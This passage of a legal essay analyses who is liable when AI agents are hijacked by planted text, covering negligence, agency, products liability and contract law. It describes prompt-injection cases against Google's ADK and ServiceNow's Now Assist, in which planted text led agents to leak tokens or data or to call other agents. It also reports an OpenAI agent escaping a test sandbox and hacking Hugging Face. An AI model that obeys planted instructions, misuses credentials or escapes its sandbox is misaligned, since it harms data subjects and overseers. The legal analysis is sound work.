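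One of Schneier's examples is a chatbot on Air Canada's website that promised a passenger, Jake Moffatt, a bereavement discount the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about $812 in damages and fees. The case is weaker support for automatic liability than it first appears, because the tribunal found ordinary negligence. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

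Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI search summaries gave wrong answers without any outsider interfering. Schneier reports that a German court held Google liable for its summaries in June 2026. A hijacked agent, however, follows a stranger's instructions, so its deployer can argue that it was no longer working for the business.

Agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others, does not settle the argument directly. The definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), requires one person (the principal) to agree that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must also consent. Software cannot consent, so a comment to section 1.04 excludes computer programs from the definition and calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Agency law can therefore apply to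 AI agents only by analogy, and the alternative is to argue that the deployer was itself careless.

### Negligent entrustment

An owner who lends a car to someone visibly drunk can be liable if that person crashes. This is negligent entrustment, meaning liability for giving a dangerous thing or power to someone the giver should know is unfit to use it safely. The owner is liable for the careless decision to lend, whether or not the driver was working for the owner.

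Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who supplies a chattel, or movable thing, for another's use can be liable for physical harm that results. The supplier must know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, whether through youth, inexperience or some other cause. The rule covers harm to the recipient and to anyone else the supplier should have expected the use to endanger.

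Giving an agent a credential looks much like lending a car to an unreliable driver. The credential is harmless in reliable hands, but the agent is known to be unreliable because strangers can manipulate it into misusing what it holds. The section's wording fits badly, though. A credential is a string of characters and not obviously a chattel, and the agent is not a person. The Restatement also limits physical harm to bodily injury and damage to land or chattels, so the section might cover a machine that an agent wrecked but would not cover a leaked record.

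Some courts have extended the rule on negligent entrustment. In Vince v. Wilson (1989), a woman paid for her grandnephew's car although, on the claimant's evidence, she knew that he had no licence and had failed the driving test several times. Vermont's highest court held that a jury could find her liable, even though she had supplied only money and had never owned the car. A court that applies the rule to someone who supplied money might also apply it to someone who supplied a password, but it would still have to treat software as the incompetent driver.

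Section 308 is broader. It makes it negligent to let a third person use a thing, or engage in an activity, that one controls if that person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others. Running an agent is an activity, so the claimant does not need a chattel, but the section still requires a third person. The attacker is a person, but the deployer never permitted the attacker to do anything.

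The sections also differ in what the defendant must have known. Under section 390, a supplier has "reason to know" something only if the facts it already has would lead a sensible person to infer it. Section 308 applies to someone who "should know", which can include a duty to find out. A shop that had never heard of prompt injection might therefore be liable under section 308 but not under section 390.

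Google's ADK repository is a good test of this view because, as Pillar Security found, the ADK team chose to give the triage agent a collaborator's access token. Google develops models and publishes research on attacks against agents, so it could hardly deny knowing that an agent reading strangers' text might follow instructions in it.

The deployer's better defence is that nobody saw how much the token could do. The researchers who found the flaw admit that it looked "almost boring" at first, in an abstract that the AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, published for the DEF CON 34 hacking conference. Getting the agent to post a comment seemed harmless, but the danger was that the comment could start other agents.

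This defence is only partly convincing. Someone who lends a car to a drunk driver can be liable without foreseeing which road the driver will take, and the researchers describe the tokens as "highly privileged" regardless of what else was running in the repository. The team could not have used this defence if it had handed out a similar credential after receiving the first report. But the programmers who installed corrupted code would mostly have lost data or money, and section 390 does not cover those losses.

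A claimant would do better to use entrustment as an illustration in an ordinary negligence claim. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts supports this approach, because conduct can lack reasonable care if it foreseeably combines with, or permits, the improper conduct of a third party. The claimant can then treat the attacker as the third party and the agent as a tool, without having to argue that a program is like an incompetent driver.

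### Careless selection and supervision

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm that its agent causes if the principal was negligent in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" the agent. Suppose a company sends a repair worker with a known history of assault into customers' homes, and the worker attacks someone. The attack was not part of the job, so the company might not be liable as an employer, but it could be liable for its own negligence in sending that worker.

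The rule is attractive in cases of planted content because it applies whether or not the agent was still doing its job. The claimant doesn't have to argue that point and can focus on what the deployer did beforehand.

Selection matters less for software than for people, because a deployer can't buy a model that is certain to ignore planted text the way an employer can hire a driver who doesn't drink. Some models resist better than others, and a deployer that gave its most sensitive work to a model with a poor record might have to explain why. Usually, though, the carelessness will be in what job the deployer gave the agent and how it supervised the agent.

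For software, training means the deployer's instructions and settings, and retaining means keeping the agent in service after a warning. ServiceNow revised its documentation after AppOmni's tests. A customer that read the new text and still left its agents grouped with administrator privileges would resemble an employer that kept a worker on after a serious complaint.

Many American courts hold an employer liable for poor supervision only if the employee committed a legal wrong, which an AI agent cannot do. Judges could relax this requirement for software, since the claim concerns the deployer's conduct, but the claim would then be no different from ordinary negligence. Another part of section 7.05, which may be more useful, requires a business with a special relationship to the victim, such as a hotel with its guests, to take reasonable care against the risk that its own agents will harm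 that person.

### Is a hijacked agent still doing its job?

Vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, would be much harsher on deployers. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), which Kolt cites, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating some software the same way. A company would be liable for an algorithm as it is for an employee if it had substantial control over the algorithm and benefited substantially from it.

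Most deployers would meet that test. Yet a Solicitors Journal survey of decisions from several common-law countries found no case directly on AI agents. Courts have generally looked to the people and companies behind software, usually without needing to call the software an employee.

If a court adopted the employment analogy, the deployer would first argue that the hijacked agent had acted outside the scope of its employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee's act falls outside that scope if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call such conduct a "frolic", a term an English judge used in 1834. The deployer could point out that copying a confidential ticket for a stranger does nothing for the employer.

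But section 7.07 depends on what the worker intended, and a deceived worker usually intends to do the job. If a caller impersonates a manager and persuades a clerk to post a file to the wrong address, the clerk is still trying to do the job. A model that mistakes a sentence in a ticket for an instruction resembles the clerk, since it has no grudge or purpose of its own.

In the English case of WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable when an internal auditor published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. A case of planted content differs because any vendetta belongs to the attacker rather than the agent.

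An American decision, Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), goes further in the claimant's favour. A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the drydock that held it. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. The sailor was not trying to serve the government, but the appeal court held the government liable because a business must answer for accidents "characteristic of its activities". Language models being fooled by text is a characteristic risk of any business that lets them read strangers' messages.

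A deployer would have a better argument if it compared the attack with theft, though the comparison fits some attacks better than others. The owner of a stolen van is not vicariously liable for the thief's driving, and a hijacked agent may seem stolen too. The comparison is fair if the attacker extracts a credential and uses it from another computer, as might have happened in the ADK case. In the ticket attack on Now Assist, however, the agent stayed on the company's platform, used the company's permissions and read its instructions in the usual way, but one of them was false.

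A second difficulty is that an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a clerk who is deceived despite taking every sensible precaution has not been careless. Courts would have to decide what counts as carelessness in an agent. A person who obeyed an order hidden in a customer's complaint would seem very careless, so if courts apply the human standard, nearly every successful attack will make the deployer liable. If they compare the agent with other agents, a model that resists attacks as well as its rivals will not count as careless, and the victim will lose. The human standard amounts to strict liability for a weakness that deployers cannot remove, and a court that adopts it should openly acknowledge that it is imposing strict liability.

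In agency law, a person acting for a principal may appoint a subagent only with the principal's actual or apparent authority. On ServiceNow's platform, the Orchestrator can bring in a second agent that no human at the customer company chose. Kolt lists whether an AI agent may delegate tasks to other agents among the questions users will have to settle. A customer that never noticed the default can argue that it gave no such authority. Those who would hold the customer liable can reply that it switched on a system advertised as finding another agent when the first gets stuck.

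### One deployer or two

A business that runs both agents cannot excuse the second agent's actions by blaming the first, because it could have examined the whole arrangement.

When two businesses deployed the agents, each can blame the other. Suppose a shop's agent reads a customer's message containing planted text and then asks a supplier's agent for the home addresses of people who bought from other shops. The supplier's agent recognises the shop's key and sends the list. The victims are the people on the list, who have never dealt with the shop.

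The supplier would probably rely on apparent authority. A principal is bound by someone who seemed to be acting for it if the other side reasonably believed this and the belief can be traced to something the principal did. The supplier's agent has no beliefs in the legal sense, but the supplier does, and it decided to trust that key because the shop had asked it to. On this argument, the request was the shop's, whatever had gone wrong inside the shop's software.

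Making the deployer liable might work between the two businesses. The law on bank transfers has a similar rule. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws on commerce that every US state has adopted in large part, a payment order can bind a bank's customer even if a thief sent it, provided that the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. In Patco Construction v. People's United Bank (2012), an appeal court held that a bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable. Thieves had used a builder's login to send more than half a million dollars out of the builder's account, and nobody acted on the unusually high risk scores that the bank's own system had given the transfers.

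None of this binds the people whose addresses leaked, because they never agreed to it. In a state that follows Dittman, the supplier has its own duty to take reasonable care of their details because it collected and stored them, and checking for a valid key is only evidence that it took some care. That evidence is strong if the request was for the delivery date of the shop's own order, but weak if a shop that had only ever asked about deliveries suddenly asked for a list of strangers' addresses. As attacks on agents become better known, it also becomes less reasonable to assume that the shop intended a request because it was sent with the shop's key.

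The supplier's duty may not extend to everyone its agent harms. If the agent sent false invoices to businesses whose data it had never held, their losses would be purely financial, and many courts would find that the supplier owed them no duty. The shop is even further removed from these victims, but it may be liable to the supplier. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can be vicariously liable for a wrong that its agent commits with apparent authority while dealing with a third party, and deceiving that party is the usual example.

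### California's Assembly Bill 316

In California, neither business can argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, and the law firm Baker Botts gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. The section bars this argument for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have harmed the claimant.

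The same section expressly allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". These exceptions appear to be a response to lobbying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, does not mention them when describing the bill. It quotes the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared losing evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

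The bill changes the law only slightly. According to the committee, no defendant was known to have succeeded with the argument the bill forbids, and claimants must still prove every element of their case. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

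The bill has little effect on the main dispute in a case of planted content. The deployer will usually blame the person who planted the text rather than claim that its agent acted by itself, and the bill allows that as evidence on causation and on others' fault. The bill matters more when a second deployer tries to blame the first deployer's agent. Since an AI agent is neither a person nor an entity in the ordinary legal sense, the second deployer would have to show what the business behind that agent did wrong.

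### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English law has no equivalent act, but an influential group of lawyers has reached a similar position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges, but Tom Whittaker, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker belonged to the expert group the drafters consulted.

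In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, summarise the statement as covering only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement therefore does not address the attacker's own liability, but its reasoning about careless deployers still applies.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) makes the central argument that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in their own right, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI. If an administrator at an English company ignored a clear warning and had an agent work on a suspicious ticket, the company would be vicariously liable for the administrator's mistake, not for the agent's.

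In its final version, the taskforce added an exception for non-delegable duties, which a business cannot discharge by handing the task to someone else. Its examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If AI causes the harm that such a duty exists to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if using AI was not negligent. This comes close to the liability Schneier wants, though only for certain relationships. A hospital whose hijacked agent changed a patient's dose could perhaps still defend itself by arguing that nobody had been careless, because English courts usually treat a non-delegable duty as a duty to see that care is taken, not a guarantee of safety.

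The statement also covers claimants who were careless themselves. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes the taskforce's view that contributory negligence, which reduces damages without eliminating them, is particularly likely to apply when the injured party was using AI commercially, for example if a user fails to intervene when errors first appear. If a deployer sues its supplier after an attack, the supplier will probably make this argument.

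### The lawsuits over OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first court case about a company's responsibility for its agents' intrusions may involve no planted content. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

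On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST did not own the hacked computers. It sued under California's unfair competition law, saying that it had to divert work and resources to the incident, and it wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on the state's computer crime statute and uses Assembly Bill 316 to block any argument that the agents did the hacking on their own. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

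The suit is only analogous to attacks that use planted text. Nobody alleges that an outsider gave OpenAI's agents their instructions, so the judge will not have to decide whether an attacker's wrongdoing excuses the company. OpenAI also both developed and ran the models, so a ruling against it would reveal little about the liability of a business that only bought an agent.

The suit may be more helpful on what a company must know. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The group's lawyers also say OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. This resembles a claim for careless supervision, and it raises the question of whether a deployer must have known about the particular intrusion or only that agents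 of this kind misbehave.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case on 16 November. Boone reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and wants it to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. That may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

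### Does agency law suit software?

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks agency law is good at identifying the problems AI agents create. An agent has information its user lacks, must interpret vague instructions, and may pass work to others. But Kolt doubts that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement used to control human agents will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and operates at great speed and scale.

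Kolt's doubts apply to the claims above. An employer who must pay for a clerk's mistakes can retrain or dismiss the clerk, and the clerk knows it, but an agent has no wages to lose. Two agents can also finish an attack before a supervisor opens the first alert, and Kolt warns that failures may spread rapidly as agents come to rely on one another. A court that holds the deployer to the standard of a good employer may therefore expect supervision that was never possible.

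This objection to making the deployer pay is weaker than it may seem. Vicarious liability puts pressure on the employer as well as the employee, and a deployer that expects to pay can still give the agent a narrower job or decide not to use one. Kolt also names liability as one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and visibility, and argues that they need new legal and technical infrastructure.

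Deven Desai, a professor of business law, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, reject the analogy more firmly. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), they argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. They would use the law of human agents to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look to engineering for ways to do both. They also worry that describing programs as representatives of people helps those who claim that software is becoming conscious.

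Much of their solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to each other. A human agent with a company credit card may overspend despite being told not to, but a program can do only what the interface at the other end accepts, so the business that runs that interface can set a limit that persuasion can't change. Their solution also includes training that aligns models with their users' interests, including a duty of loyalty borrowed from agency law.

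Their account of software is convincing, and it supports suing deployers for negligence. If a business can fix in code what its agent may do, then choosing those limits carelessly is a human act for which the business can be held responsible. But an interface checks whether the account that sent a request has permission to make it. In both demonstrations the accounts had the necessary permissions, so the attack succeeded even though the interfaces worked. Preventing it would have required someone to notice that the permissions were too wide for an agent that read strangers' text.

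### Deployers that cannot judge the risk

The deployer may be a dentist with six employees and a booking agent bought by subscription. A small business cannot test a model or inspect the platform, and it may not know that its agent can call others. AppOmni found that even ServiceNow's customers, often large organisations, tend not to realise that the platform has grouped their agents.

Contracts may make the problem worse. A&O Shearman, commenting on the UK statement, expects negligence claims to fall mostly on application developers and deployers unless a contract moves the risk elsewhere. It calls these firms the "squeezed middle" because they may accept liability to their customers but be unable to pass the loss back to the model's supplier. A dentist has even less chance of negotiating a contract that lets them pass the loss back.

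Small size has never been a general excuse from liability. A restaurant with one delivery driver is liable for that driver's carelessness, just as a national chain is. A stranger hit by the driver's scooter is even less able to judge the risk than the restaurant, which can at least buy insurance and decide whether to deliver at all. Likewise, a dentist who deploys an agent can insure against the harm it causes or decide not to use it, and the people it harms are even less able to judge the risk.

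The comparison is limited, though, because the dentist has only what the vendor chose to disclose. The restaurant's owner knows what bad driving looks like, can notice when a driver arrives smelling of drink, and can buy insurance at a price based on decades of crashes. Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care can mean when the deployer cannot really predict the system's behaviour. In the dentist's case, it may mean little more than reading the warnings, leaving the safe settings on and not connecting the agent to patients' records without a good reason.

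Negligence can make this allowance because what a reasonable deployer would do depends partly on what it could have known, but vicarious liability and strict liability cannot. Singapore's government raised strict liability as one possible policy in a discussion paper in May 2026. Solicitors Journal also describes a compromise that some commentators draw from the law on animals. The keeper of a domestic animal is generally liable only if they were at fault or the animal was known to be vicious, while the keeper of a wild animal is liable regardless. A simple AI tool might be treated like a domestic animal, and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions like a wild one.

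For planted content, an agent's permissions are a better measure of danger than its independence. A very independent agent that can only suggest appointment times is less dangerous than a simple one that can read every patient's file. If a court or legislature wanted to impose strict liability, it would be easiest to justify for a business that knowingly gave an agent wide powers and let strangers write to it, and hardest to justify for a customer whose supplier had combined those two features by default.

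## The view that the suppliers of the platform, tools and model should be liable

When the supplier, not the customer, chose a risky combination of agents, the supplier is the natural defendant. In ServiceNow's Now Assist, the two agents were grouped together and discoverable by default. AppOmni reports that most users, and even the platform's administrators, are unaware of the background software that passes work between agents.

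The economic argument for making suppliers liable is that they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, calls the developer the "least cost avoider" because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost over all its customers through the price. The argument is strongest for default settings. ServiceNow could change a default for all its customers at once, whereas each customer has to learn that the setting exists and then find it.

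Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank policy brief, reaches a similar view from British law on self-driving cars. When such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is not held responsible for how it drives. An insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The brief similarly proposes shifting liability towards developers as users have less control over their agents. But a business that deploys an agent can usually decide what it may read and change, which gives the business some control that a passenger lacks. The comparison therefore suits hidden defaults better than permissions that a customer knowingly granted.

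The tool vendor that sells the platform and the developer that trained the language model made different choices, and the case against the vendor is much stronger.

### The defaults as a design defect

In American law, the seller of a defective product can be liable to people it injures even if they have no contract with the seller. Many courts follow section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under that section, a product has a manufacturing defect if the item departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the seller is liable however careful it was. ServiceNow's position that its agents work as intended is a good defense to a manufacturing defect claim, but not to a claim that the intended design is itself defective.

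Under section 2(b), a design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test because the court weighs the danger of the design against its benefits and the cost of the alternative. Herbosch notes that courts usually treat harmful AI output as a design defect of this kind. The test resembles the negligence formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

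Suppose that shipping agents with discovery switched off would cost each customer $100 a year in an administrator's time. If leaving it on by default gives each customer a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $500 a year and the default fails the test. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $50 and the default passes. These figures are invented to show how much the result depends on how often attacks happen.

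The claimant should have little trouble showing that a safer design was possible. AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different jobs on separate teams and to require a person's approval before powerful tools run. The platform already supports both measures, and ServiceNow could have made them the defaults. It already keeps a related setting off by default, which would make all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

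ServiceNow would reply that discovery is part of what customers pay for, and a court must count that benefit. But the fair comparison is between having discovery on by default and having it off by default. Off is safer, and customers could still do the work of switching discovery on for the agents that need it.

States differ on who has the burden of proof in design-defect claims. Under the Restatement, the claimant must prove that the alternative design was reasonable, which usually means hiring an expert. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, quotes California's standard jury instruction, which is more favorable to claimants. Once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

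### When the customer could have changed the settings

The vendor's best reply is that the customer chose the settings. AppOmni's research gives this some support, since it found that the attack relied only on settings the customer controlled. Herbosch would also hold users responsible when they understand a danger, such as a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate.

American courts have dealt with a similar argument about optional safety equipment. In Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999), a school bus company had declined to buy optional reversing alarms, and a reversing bus hit one of the company's drivers. New York's highest court held that the bus was not defective. A maker may leave a safety device optional if the buyer knows the product well, knows the device is available and can weigh the risks of its own use, and if the product is reasonably safe without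 the device in some normal uses.

A large company whose security staff read ServiceNow's revised documentation and still left its agents grouped together would fit that rule. A customer that did not know the platform had grouped its agents would not, because it could not weigh an option it did not know about. The vendor's reply is therefore strong against only some customers, and whether it succeeds may depend on the vendor's own records of what it told each customer and when.

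The reply is also weaker against outsiders, such as someone whose details were in the leaked ticket, because they had no access to the settings. The customer's choice may still bear on whether the design was reasonable.

### Warnings

Under section 2(c), a product can also be defective because the seller left out a reasonable warning or instruction. ServiceNow revised its documentation after AppOmni's report, so a customer attacked now will find it harder to argue that it wasn't warned. A customer attacked before the revision would have a stronger claim, although the federal rules of evidence generally stop claimants from using an improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier warning was inadequate.

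The claimant must also show that a better warning would have made a difference, which is hard when few administrators read every page of a manual. Ramakrishnan describes how courts ease this problem with a "heeding presumption", which lets a claimant reach the jury with fairly weak evidence that the customer would have followed the warning.

Under a comment to section 2, a warning does not excuse a design that the seller could reasonably have made safer. This matters for planted content because the danger is hard to explain. Herbosch accepts that the complexity of many AI systems limits what a warning can convey. An administrator might understand that a ticket can contain hostile text without realizing that the agent reading it can call another agent that nobody mentioned.

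### Does software count as a product?

These claims assume that the platform is a product. The products Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible thing sold for use or consumption, but it also includes other things, such as electricity, that people buy and use in a similar way.

The leading AI case is Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a Florida mother alleged that the design of a chatbot app led to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

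Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. In Ameer v. Lyft (2025), a Missouri appeal court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some design features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software in general is a product or a service.

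Customers pay for access to ServiceNow's platform and configure it themselves, so it looks more like a service than a phone app does. But the distinction in Garcia helps a claimant here, because the complaint would be about how the platform connects agents, not about any idea an agent expressed.

If a court decided that the platform was a service, the claimant could still sue in negligence and make much the same argument, because, as Ramakrishnan points out, the risk-utility test is already close to negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that judges would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least where they regard the technology as good for society. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while standards of good practice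 are still emerging. Calo is probably right, but a claimant challenging ServiceNow's defaults does not need strict liability.

### The argument for relying on negligence

Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that negligence should be the main law for AI developers, with products liability at most a supplement. One reason is that products liability covers only things sold or distributed commercially. Google ran the ADK triage agent on its own repository and did not sell it, so a person harmed through that agent would probably have no products claim. Google would still owe whatever duty of care negligence law imposes. Products liability could cover the toolkit itself, because giving software away to promote other commercial services can count as commercial distribution.

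Another reason is that products liability tends to assess safety from the buyer's point of view. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), people harmed by the Oklahoma City bombing sued the makers of fertiliser that they said had gone into the bomb. A federal appeal court rejected their defect claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A vendor could likewise argue that its agents performed as the business that bought them expected. The people whose records leak are not the buyers, and negligence takes their interests into account directly.

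Products liability also directs a jury to the finished design, though the complaint may be about conduct. If a vendor's staff ignored an alert that one customer's agents had begun copying confidential records into strangers' tickets, an instruction to consider the cost of "an alternative design" would not help the jury much. The jury could instead ask whether a reasonable company would have acted on the alert.

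A victim who sues for negligence must prove carelessness inside a company whose records they have never seen. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make this easier. If a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the jury could infer carelessness from that fact alone, and the developer could answer with its own evidence. The doctrine seems to fit an agent that gives a stranger a password. But the inference is less obvious given that the security agencies say no developer can make its model immune to planted content. It also does not help a jury decide whether the carelessness was in the model, the platform or the customer's settings.

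Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for danger. A vendor that measures how often its agents obey planted text creates evidence that it knew about the problem. The effect exists under any liability rule, but Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to make it worse, because a company could not use its testing to show it had taken care.

### The model developer

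Section 5 of the products Restatement covers companies that sell components, such as the language model inside an agent. They are liable if the component is defective and the defect causes the harm. They are also liable if they took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. A valve maker is not liable merely because a customer fits its valve to a badly designed boiler.

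A victim would struggle to prove that the model itself is defective. No developer has a model immune to planted content, so the victim could not point to one as a reasonable alternative. They would have to show something narrower, for example that the developer skipped a kind of training that its rivals used. Herbosch suggests that courts could treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable even if they had taken care. That would help victims considerably, but it would change the law.

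Liability for integration depends on how closely the developer worked with the company that built the product. In Garcia, the judge also let claims against Google continue, on allegations that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app. A developer that offers the same general model to every customer has done nothing comparable. ServiceNow's customers could use ServiceNow's own model or one from OpenAI. When they used ServiceNow's model, the company was both vendor and developer, so it could not blame a model supplier. When they used OpenAI's, OpenAI could argue that it had no part in deciding to group agents or make them discoverable. The component rule also fits badly when agents connect only while they are running, though this matters more for dividing the loss.

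Ramakrishnan does not expect developers to escape liability for negligence by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's behaviour, because a company can be negligent in releasing something too dangerous to release at all. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour in which a developer had tried this defence. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

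Most examples in that discussion involve models that do something terrible without a stranger's interference, such as encouraging a teenager to kill himself. A victim of planted content has a harder case against the developer, which can say that it warned customers not to rely on the model to refuse planted instructions, and that whoever set the agent's permissions could have limited the damage. This defence is strong if the developer published honest test results and weak if it advertised the model as safe to use on strangers' text. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility. That may be right for a model that misbehaves on its own, but when a stranger deceives the model, the size of the loss depends mostly on what the vendor and the deployer allowed it to do.

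### Losses that are only financial

Even a claimant who proves a defect may recover nothing if the only loss is money. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse tort damages for financial loss unless it results from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's other property. When a buyer sues a seller, the usual reason is that their contract should decide who bears such losses. In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines. The Supreme Court rejected the tort claim because the faulty turbines had damaged only themselves.

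A business that paid for investigators and lost customers after an agent leaked its records would face the same objection. Its claim would be stronger if the agent had destroyed other property the business owned, but it is unclear whether deleted records count as property for this purpose. In a 2003 insurance dispute involving America Online, a federal appeals court held that computer data is not tangible property.

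When the parties are strangers, courts use the rule to prevent liability without any obvious limit. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a company's finances. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that, on this reasoning, a careless developer whose agent defrauds someone may owe that person nothing. To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Ramakrishnan finds some support in Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, in which the same court upheld a claim for financial loss against an investment bank that knew or should have known that its employee might commit fraud.

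Ramakrishnan's proposal covers only some attacks that use planted content. A clerk who is tricked into posting a file to the wrong person commits no crime, so an agent that copies a ticket on a false instruction may not trigger the duty. An agent that forges an approval or steals a credential is closer to what Ramakrishnan has in mind.

Dittman gives people whose details leak a better basis for suing in Pennsylvania, but the defendant in that case was an employer that had collected and stored the details. A vendor that only supplied software can argue that it did neither, though this is harder for a vendor that hosts its customers' records.

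### Contract terms

Contracts for business software usually limit what the vendor must pay. A common clause caps damages at the fees the customer paid in the past twelve months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. A customer that paid $200,000 a year and lost $5 million would recover at most $200,000.

American courts normally enforce these terms between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which courts often apply to software, a seller may exclude indirect losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, and courts do not presume that an exclusion of commercial loss is unconscionable. Some states make an exception for gross negligence. In Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992), a fire-alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the company could not rely on the limits in its contract if a jury found its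 conduct grossly negligent. A vendor that kept a dangerous default after learning that attackers were exploiting it would also risk losing the protection of its contract.

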